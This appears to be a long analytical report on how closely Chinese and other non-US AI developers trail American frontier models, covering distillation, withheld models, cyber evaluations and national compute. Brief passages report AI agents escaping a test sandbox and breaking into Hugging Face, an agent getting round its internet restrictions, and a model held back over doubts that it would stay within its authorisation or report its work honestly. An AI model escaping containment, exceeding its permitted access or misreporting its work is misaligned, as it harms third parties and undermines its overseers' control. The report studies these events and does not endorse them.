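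Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max matched GPT-5 on Epoch's index on 20 April, two days before the first exchange in Anthropic's June count. The exchanges in the two published counts can't explain that result. Alibaba may have collected Claude's answers earlier, or used the later ones for other versions.

Some of the exchanges may not have been for training. According to Infobae, Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed about 300,000 requests from its customers to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot could have saved those answers as training data, but it could also have only wanted to please its customers. The number of exchanges therefore doesn't measure how much a company's models learned from Claude.

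### What outsiders can check

Chinese replies have mostly attacked the motive for the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian says that distillation is common across the industry and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Tian isn't a neutral expert, since Anthropic later named SenseTime among seven Chinese laboratories that had distilled Claude. He is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't address the claim about fraudulent accounts.

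Anthropic has its own reasons for publicising the campaigns. It wants investors to believe that competitors can't easily copy its models. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects this issue to the company's planned stock market listing. Anthropic also argues that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are. Its own use of other people's work weakens its moral position, but not its evidence. It paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026).

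Outsiders can't inspect the logs behind the counts. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and details attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same activity in some cases. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. This makes the accusations more credible, but the agencies may have relied partly on the accusing companies' logs.

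Chinese publications are easier to check. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) examines academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe distillation, including unauthorised distillation. CNAS cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Such evidence makes a blanket denial hard to believe, but papers by one group of researchers can't show how much distillation from Claude contributed to a particular commercial model.

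CNAS adds that technically skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to keep distilling if they gained nothing from it. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show how much they gain, because a company would distill whether it saved two weeks or six months if the answers were cheap enough.

### How many months distillation is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months by which China should trail based on compute alone. It had only limited evidence for this estimate, including DeepSeek's R1 experiments.

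At IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, the 6.5 months recovered through distillation equal two doublings, or four times as much compute. That would reduce a sixteenfold American advantage to an effective fourfold one. The fourfold figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of "several times", but both estimates draw on the same R1 experiments, so they don't confirm each other. If distillation were worth only twice as much compute, it would recover 3.25 months, and if it were worth eight times as much, it would recover almost ten.

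The estimate is less well supported than it looks. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves a gap close to the seven months that Epoch observes, but a smaller effect of distillation could produce the same gap if combined with good Chinese research or a concentration of chips on a few models. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat more than 6.5 months, because followers also gain from cheaper data, stolen secrets and news of promising methods.

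Kyle Chan told Congress that distillation campaigns are serious but "do not fully explain" China's progress. Chan (2026) argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese work. For example, DeepSeek developed a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate different parts of a text, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot has its own design, which handles up to a million tokens with much less memory and compute. Toner goes further than Chan and thinks distillation is unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up, although she says public information isn't enough to determine how large its role is.

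Chan's position is compatible with IFP's estimate. A company needs engineers, chips and a good pretrained model before it can make much use of Claude's answers, so distillation can save a Chinese developer six months without explaining most of the developer's achievements. Toner's view is harder to reconcile with the estimate, in which distillation cancels half of the lead that America's extra compute should produce.

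The House committees put the most weight on copying. Their joint report finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but one of their own examples complicates this. They cite an American developer's assessment that Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.3, can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. Anthropic says that Z.ai extracted cyber skills from American models to build GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. But Infobae reports that Z.ai gave up trying to copy these skills from Anthropic's newer Fable model and turned to Opus 4.6, which was much weaker than Mythos. If the assessment is right, GLM-5.3 has stronger cyber skills than Opus 4.6, so Z.ai either got the additional skills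 from other American models or developed many of them itself.

### Stolen secrets and weights

Theft could save a follower far more time than distillation would. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without needing the research team, the months of work or the money to train it. Toner says that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, so stealing it would be difficult but possible. The thief could run the model, modify it and use it to generate unlimited training data. The follower's lag on that model would shrink from months to however long the theft took. The thief would still need the developer's methods and plenty of compute to build the next one.

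The known cases involve secrets other than the weights of a finished model. In 2023 a hacker stole details of how OpenAI develops its technology from the company's internal messages. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. Toner doesn't attribute the OpenAI or Mercor break-ins to China.

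Because of that record, estimates of China's dependence on American AI include little or nothing for stolen weights. But the record can't rule out a theft that nobody has discovered or disclosed, and a single successful theft could make those estimates badly wrong. Toner warns Congress not to focus so much on distillation that companies neglect protection against spies and hackers.

### The defences of autumn 2026

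Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. In October Anthropic described further measures, including tighter control over how reasoning data moves between accounts, and bans and usage limits for persistent offenders. It said distillers harvested 90 to 99 per cent less reasoning as a result, and its filter wrongly flagged less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate use, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent, ChinaTalk reports.

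These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic can't count harvesting it fails to detect. Even a 99 per cent cut might leave a useful amount. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for the February campaigns, 151 million of them would contain 1.4 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 14 billion to 38 billion tokens, or two to six times the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The comparison is rough because the percentages cover reasoning, while the token estimate covers everything in the exchanges. Newer models may also need more data to improve.

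Hiding a model's reasoning protects mathematical skill well when the visible answer is a single number, but it protects programming less, because the customer has to receive the code. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers have learned most from American models in programming, which is also the skill most useful for building better AI systems. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards.

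How well one company's defences work also depends on its competitors. Chinese developers can turn to another American model, and once one developer has trained an open-weight model on American models' answers, the others can distil from it freely. CNAS notes that when a distiller spreads its requests over several companies, each company sees only part of the campaign, and privacy rules limit what the companies can share.

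Early signs suggest that better protection can slow a follower. Z.ai's move from Fable to Opus 4.6 left it learning from an older model, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed American safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5. But stronger protection costs American companies money. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, and Toner warns that stricter filters are likely to block legitimate customers too. Epoch AI notes that frontier developers could make distillation much harder by limiting their most powerful models to internal use or a few selected customers.

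## What happened when developers held models back

The best-known early case of a developer holding back a language model is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first published only a version about a twelfth that size. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, it had released two medium-sized versions, and universities had studied how convincing GPT-2's text was and how well software could detect it.

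OpenAI had already described its method in a paper, so the graduates mainly needed money. The company said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The GPT-2 case shows how quickly others could copy a withheld model, but because the model probably posed little danger, the case is poor evidence on whether a delay protects anyone.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had a stronger reason to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. According to the company, the model had independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They received up to $100 million in credits to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

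Within weeks, an American competitor, OpenAI, put GPT-5.5 on general sale with safeguards, and many tests showed little difference between it and Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some of those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, while others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. By this measure, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The gap between them is four or five months of progress, although the margins of error overlap.

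Glasswing partners used their head start to look for flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

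The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those tools. The security start-up AISLE also claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

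Epoch AI therefore can't tell how much of the rise in discoveries came from a better model and how much from the sudden increase in spending. This affects the case for withholding, because if older models could have found most of the same flaws, defenders could have started earlier with tools that anyone could buy. Mythos Preview had clearer advantages in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious, so people needed less time to check its findings.

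Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. A post on the programming blog jyn.dev argues that installation is the hard part, because critical systems often need a technician on site or a carefully staged update. Big software companies can fix their own code in a few months, but a hospital or power company may take much longer to install the fix.

### The 32-step attack

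UK AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", gives the best dated record of how long the advantage lasted. A model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally taking the company's data. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack by any model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, and UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July:

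| Model | Result published | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 | 17 |
| Leading American models | July | 6 and 7 for the best two | 28.5 |

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights soon afterwards. So an open-weight model had completed the attack less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though one completion doesn't show that Kimi K3 had caught up.

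Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds three times in ten on average would still complete one or none of its ten attempts in about 15 per cent of such tests, so the count alone can't rule out that Kimi K3 was as good as the first Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 is very unlikely to have matched the best models of July, because a model that succeeds six times in ten would do as badly in only about 0.2 per cent of tests.

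The average number of steps is more informative because it uses all ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged one step more than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and five steps fewer than the first Mythos Preview. That makes it about five months behind. The gap with Mythos Preview may be larger than five steps suggests, since later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed.

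Kimi K3's results in two evaluations support the same conclusion. It failed to run its own code on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. In a separate evaluation, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks much better than GLM-5.2, but had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

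An attacker may not need a reliable model, because ten independent attempts with a one in ten chance each give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But "The Last Ones" has no defenders, includes a route that its designers planted, and doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms. On a real network, the first few failures might alert somebody. The result suggests that small, poorly defended companies had reason to worry about open-weight models by August, but it is much weaker evidence of danger to well-defended ones.

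### The June licence requirement

On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Days later the US Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that this included foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

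According to *China claims to have developed AI 'cyber nuclear weapon'* (Titcomb, 2026), the government feared that hackers could get round the models' safeguards. It lifted the requirement after about 18 days. In July, a US official told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the controls had been effective in "ensuring Anthropic worked with the administration". The delay therefore mainly gave Washington bargaining power over a developer.

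Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the American models without warning. No rival could have built a comparable model during the 18-day shutdown, but customers could switch to one that already existed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out at the time that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was now the highest-ranked model on Arena's web-page leaderboard that people could use.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

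In August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of what hackers might do with it. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules, and later confirmed that rating. Fortune (2026) explains that a Critical model can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight.

OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about a month after announcing the delay. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a small group of testers would get its full capabilities. During the delay, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer restrictions on security work (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). It also strengthened Astra's refusals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused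 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

By December, no open-weight model had a published result matching Astra's best. UK AISI tested Astra on a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which has modern defences and no planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in all 11 of its finished runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. However, a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, and nobody was monitoring the network for intruders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

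According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to reach Astra's cyber ability during 2027, assuming they trail by four to six months. A lag of that length, counted from Astra's release, would end between January and March.

A test by the evaluation company Vals suggests the gap is already small for some kinds of attack. The-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks in two simulated company networks, while OpenAI's best restricted cyber model completed 81 per cent. DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 per attack, and GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, cost $17 to $46. But both models usually complete these tasks, so the eight-point difference doesn't show how DeepSeek would do on a network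 like Zero Energy.

OpenAI held back Astra's first update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September for a different reason. It was not satisfied that the model would stay within what users had authorised or report properly on its work. Rivals had nothing to catch up with, because OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. The new model was also better at hacking. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says that in an internal test on browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The delay gave OpenAI time to add safeguards, but the underlying hacking ability kept growing.

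These restrictions also affect defenders. OpenAI admits that GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work. In July, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with American models, but their safeguards hindered the work. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, according to Fortune (2026). A developer can reduce this problem by vetting defenders in advance, but a company under attack for the first time may not have been vetted.

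### Whether rivals slowed during the training pauses

In August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond controlled release and paused some of their training. These pauses come closer to testing whether rivals slow down when a leader does.

For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It said it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) called the pause brief, but said in mid-November that OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

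Chinese companies continued to release models throughout this period. On 14 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Chinese laboratories as "forging ahead" while some American ones delayed releases. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and Tencent with Hy4 in November.

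Some of these companies became more careful about what they released. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and held back the weights for two weeks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot and Tencent reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without weights. They link the changes to signals from Beijing, including an October proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

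That proposal can't explain Z.ai's decision in August, although Chinese officials had already discussed restrictions with companies by early July. Z.ai may have been copying Glasswing, responding to regulators or worried about its own model. Whatever the reason, it changed how it released GLM-5.3 and shortened the wait for outsiders to two weeks, which showed some restraint but was far from a slowdown.

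The pauses are a weak test of whether American restraint slows China, because they were short and covered only part of the companies' work. The Chinese models released in those months had been in development long before. American companies also kept selling their existing models, so Chinese developers could still train on those models' answers. If followers trail by four to seven months, any effect of the August pause would appear between December 2026 and March 2027. By then it will be hard to separate from the effects of the November chip rule and the new defences against distillation.

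The pauses do provide some evidence against the opposite fear, that a developer will lose its lead if it stops for a few weeks. At the end of November the gap was still six to seven months, about its usual length. OpenAI had released a stronger version of Astra in the meantime. But a few weeks is short compared with a lead of that size, so this outcome doesn't show that a six-month pause would have as little effect on the lead.

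### Predictions of a Chinese Mythos

Restricted access to Mythos gave some people in China a reason to want their own version. Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that in June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. He also announced a "Chinese version of Mythos", called Tulongfeng. But Titcomb reports that Zhou conceded it was less powerful and would need to work with Qihoo's other tools to match Anthropic's model. Zhou sells security products, so he has an interest in both raising the alarm about Mythos and promoting Tulongfeng as the response.

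Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie predicted to Elon Musk on X that a Chinese model would equal Mythos by the end of 2026. Musk expected one in early 2027. Their forecasts are easier to check for hacking ability than for everything else Mythos can do.

GLM-5.3 arguably met Tang's deadline in August. The American developer whose assessment the House committees cited thought GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Z.ai's headline result is less convincing. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But CyberGym tests only whether a model can crash a program through a flaw that has been described to it, and Epoch AI thinks the benchmark can essentially no longer distinguish the best models.

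Kimi K3.1 Pro has the stronger claim to have matched Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot's model scored 81 on the company's internal cyber benchmark, up from 33 for Kimi K3, and came within three percentage points of Mythos 5 on one important test. Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, so a model that close to it would be about level with Mythos Preview. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November, seven months after Anthropic's announcement.

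Those scores come from Moonshot. Maier (2026) warned in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, at the model's launch, that outsiders could not check them until the company released the weights. Artificial Analysis has since confirmed that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model on its cyber tests, but that comparison leaves out Mythos. Public leaderboards also misled people in July, when Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Kimi K3 had caught up. The obvious check is to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, where its predecessor fell short.

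Tang's prediction therefore looks roughly right for hacking, if Moonshot's figures hold up, but it remains unproven for Mythos's abilities as a whole. For those broader abilities, scaling01's trend lines give dates between late December and March, which would fit Musk's guess at least as well as Tang's.

Moonshot's experience also shows why a skill like hacking is hard to hold back. The company says it removed dangerous cyber material from the training data, which lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. The score still rose by 48 points, because better general programming data also made the model better at hacking. A developer that wants to sell a good programming model can reduce this side effect but probably can't avoid it.

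### What a head start can be used for

The Mythos case suggests that when a developer withholds a model, anyone can download something similar about four to seven months later. The lag is four months if GLM-5.3 counts as similar, and seven if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does. UK AISI measured the same range for earlier open-weight models and describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Withholding the model did not keep the ability exclusive to one company for even that long, because OpenAI was selling a close substitute within weeks.

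A few months are useful in cybersecurity because the withheld model can help reduce the danger. Mythos Preview could find a flaw, the software's maker could repair it, and every user who installed the repair would be protected if a later model found the same flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski say that most successful intrusions still rely on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and systems that nobody has updated. Organisations can also fix many of those without a frontier model, as long as they have some warning.

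Attackers are already using AI models they can download. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The NCSC now advises organisations to install security updates within hours and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Defenders with early access to closed models keep some advantage even after an open model catches up, because by then they have a newer closed one. But only organisations the developer has chosen to include get this advantage.

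UK AISI warns that its measurements cover only hacking, and the reasoning applies poorly to some other dangers. In biology, a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus might also help researchers design a vaccine, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which set a record, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. A seven-month head start would be too short for that, and defenders might not know which virus to prepare for. They could use the time for more general measures, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders, but many of these measures need new laws or international agreements, which rarely take less than a year.

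If a model's main danger is that it speeds up AI research, a controlled release might achieve even less. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. A developer that kept such a model to itself could still use it to build the next one. Outsiders would gain no obvious way to prepare, and the developer would probably move further ahead during the delay.

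## What other states can build and what they can block

When a US licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off its newest models in June 2026, no US ally had a domestic model of similar strength. A state in that position can train its own frontier model, adapt another developer's open weights, or pay for several foreign models and combine them. A few states also control something that American and Chinese developers need, which might let them slow the development of models they can't build themselves.

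### Training a national model

France has come closest. Its leading AI company, Mistral, launched Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 6 October, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Mistral now lists it as an open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model outside the United States and China. Any South Korean, Japanese, Emirati, Indian or British model that Artificial Analysis had tested by then must have scored lower.

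The scores below come from the version of Artificial Analysis's index in use that month. The scores for the closed models and Large 3 are from Xataka's *Mistral da su mayor salto hasta ahora*.

| Model | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 53 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 44 |
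| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | France | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 9 |

Nobody has published an estimate of how many months Large 4 trails the American frontier, but a comparison with Kimi K3 gives a rough minimum. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 almost three months before Large 4, and scaling01 estimated that it was already 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the frontier at launch. Large 4 scored lower than Kimi K3, so it was probably at least seven months behind when it launched. This assumes that Epoch's index, which scaling01 used, would also rank Kimi K3 above Large 4.

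Mistral's chip count suggests a longer lag. IO+ reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Woodward and Rogoyski give 100,000 chips as the normal size of a frontier cluster in 2026, about 26 times as many. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, that gap amounts to a lag of about 15 months. This is only a rough estimate because chip counts don't reflect how long each company trains.

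Large 4 is still a big improvement on Large 3. Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 older Nvidia H200s, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. The newer chips are perhaps two and a half times as fast, so Mistral roughly tripled its hardware. That probably explains only a small part of the jump from 9 to 38. Better methods and data must have helped, and Large 4 can also reason at length before it answers.

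Mistral says Large 4's score of 81.7 per cent on one of Artificial Analysis's cyber tests is the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 per cent on that test and GPT-6 Astra scored zero, but Tom's Hardware notes that both declined some of the tasks. On another test in the same set, Astra scored 37 per cent and Large 4 scored 16 per cent. Large 4's result on the first test therefore doesn't show that France leads in cyber ability, though it shows why a European bank testing its own defences might prefer a weaker model that will do the work.

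Staying this close to the frontier gets more expensive every year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. A state with a flat budget would still benefit from better algorithms and chips, but so would the leader, whose budget would also be growing. At the Institute for Progress's rate, the state would fall another four to six months behind each year.

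The same progress reduces the compute needed to reach any given level of ability, which halves about every eight months through better algorithms alone. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that only the United States and China are credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. They wrote before Mistral released Large 4, but that model gives little reason to change their conclusion, since Mistral remains well behind and trains on American chips.

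Most of the plans in the next table come from Woodward and Rogoyski. The South Korean figure is from Nvidia's announcement in October 2025.

| State | Compute built or planned | Main foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Five-gigawatt campus | American chips, supplied on American terms |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American technology and rules |
| European Union | Four or five centres with about 100,000 processors each | Imported processors |
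| South Korea | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips for government and industry | American chips |
| United Kingdom | Twentyfold growth in public compute by 2030 | American chips and frontier models |
| India | Supercomputer financed by the UAE | Foreign capital and chips |

The European centres combined would have fewer processors than Colossus 2, an American data centre with about 550,000. They would also pay about twice the American price for electricity. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five megawatts, while a single frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain has strong researchers, but Google's parent company owns its best-known laboratory, DeepMind.

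Money alone doesn't make a state independent either. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, yet it had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security index of national programmes, in which about 70 per cent of projects had a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American. Axios reported that even Domyn, an Italian company that in June announced a model for all 24 official EU languages, built its supercomputer with Nvidia.

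### Adapting open weights

A government that only wants the best model it can run itself would do better to download one, because it would not have to pay for the training. In October, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored eight points more than Large 4. It cost $0.13 per task on the index, against $1.13 for Large 4 at its list price.

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that holding a model's weights gives a government real control, because no supplier can take them back. He is right that suppliers can't take them back. He also claims that open models have reached frontier performance, but by October the best of them was still 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

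A state that has a model's weights also needs the hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which means eight servers costing a few million dollars. A service for a whole government would need many more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic data centres for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would add a few million. Many small states could afford that, though most would have to buy the chips from an American company.

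Downloaded models also become outdated, so a state that relies on Chinese weights needs Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones, and Alibaba has already withheld those of its latest flagship. The US government could also restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. In July, after reports that it might do so, 179 founders and companies wrote to the government in favour of keeping the models available. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copies and keep enough chips to run them, since a download site can close as easily as an API.

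An older model is usually good enough for sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which updates to install first. But Woodward and Rogoyski call a capability that trails the frontier "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better.

### Combining foreign models

The Tokyo company Sakana AI took another approach in June with Fugu, a language model that passes a customer's request to other companies' models. A stronger version, Fugu Ultra, can have several of those models work together. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* promises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

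Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains how the basic version learned to choose. Sakana ran every model in its pool several times on a large set of questions with known answers, then averaged each model's marks. If model j averaged a mark of rⱼ on a question, Fugu learned to choose it with a probability proportional to

e^(rⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly Fugu favours the best model. With average marks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and τ set at 0.2 for illustration, the three probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Sakana then adjusted Fugu on longer programming jobs, where a model that is good at planning may be bad at editing files.

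Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it chooses a model, the model's task and which earlier answers the model may see. In training, a plan scored zero if the software couldn't read it, half a mark if the final answer was wrong and a full mark if the answer was right. The system could learn, for example, to have one model write a program and another check it.

Fugu Ultra beat all three models that Sakana names as part of its pool (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) on seven of 11 benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. Its scores averaged 1.5 points above the best of the three on each benchmark, with the largest gains in programming. Sakana also claims that Fugu Ultra matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which are not in the pool.

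Early users were less impressed, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026). Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, found Fugu Ultra very slow, since his usual programming tests took 30 minutes, and thought the results were worse than Fable's. Other users rated its code reviews about as good as those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. These trials were informal, but they suggest that Fugu Ultra matched Fable more closely on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

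Sakana's claim about export rules is true only in a narrow sense. Fugu came out while Anthropic's newest models were under the licence requirement, and it could operate because it didn't use them. If one supplier withdraws, Fugu can send the work to another. But the three models Sakana names all come from American companies, so the US government could cut off all three with a rule like the one in June, which would cover a company in Tokyo.

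The Decoder makes the same objection, that Fugu has fewer options if several providers restrict access at once. Sakana AI plans to add open models and some of its own. If only those were available, a Japanese customer would again rely on open weights, though combining them might give slightly better results. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different frontier countries, plus an open-weight model run domestically. The three models Sakana names don't meet that standard.

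### Blocking machines, chips and memory

States that can't match frontier models may still be able to slow their development, because very few companies make the equipment needed to build them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

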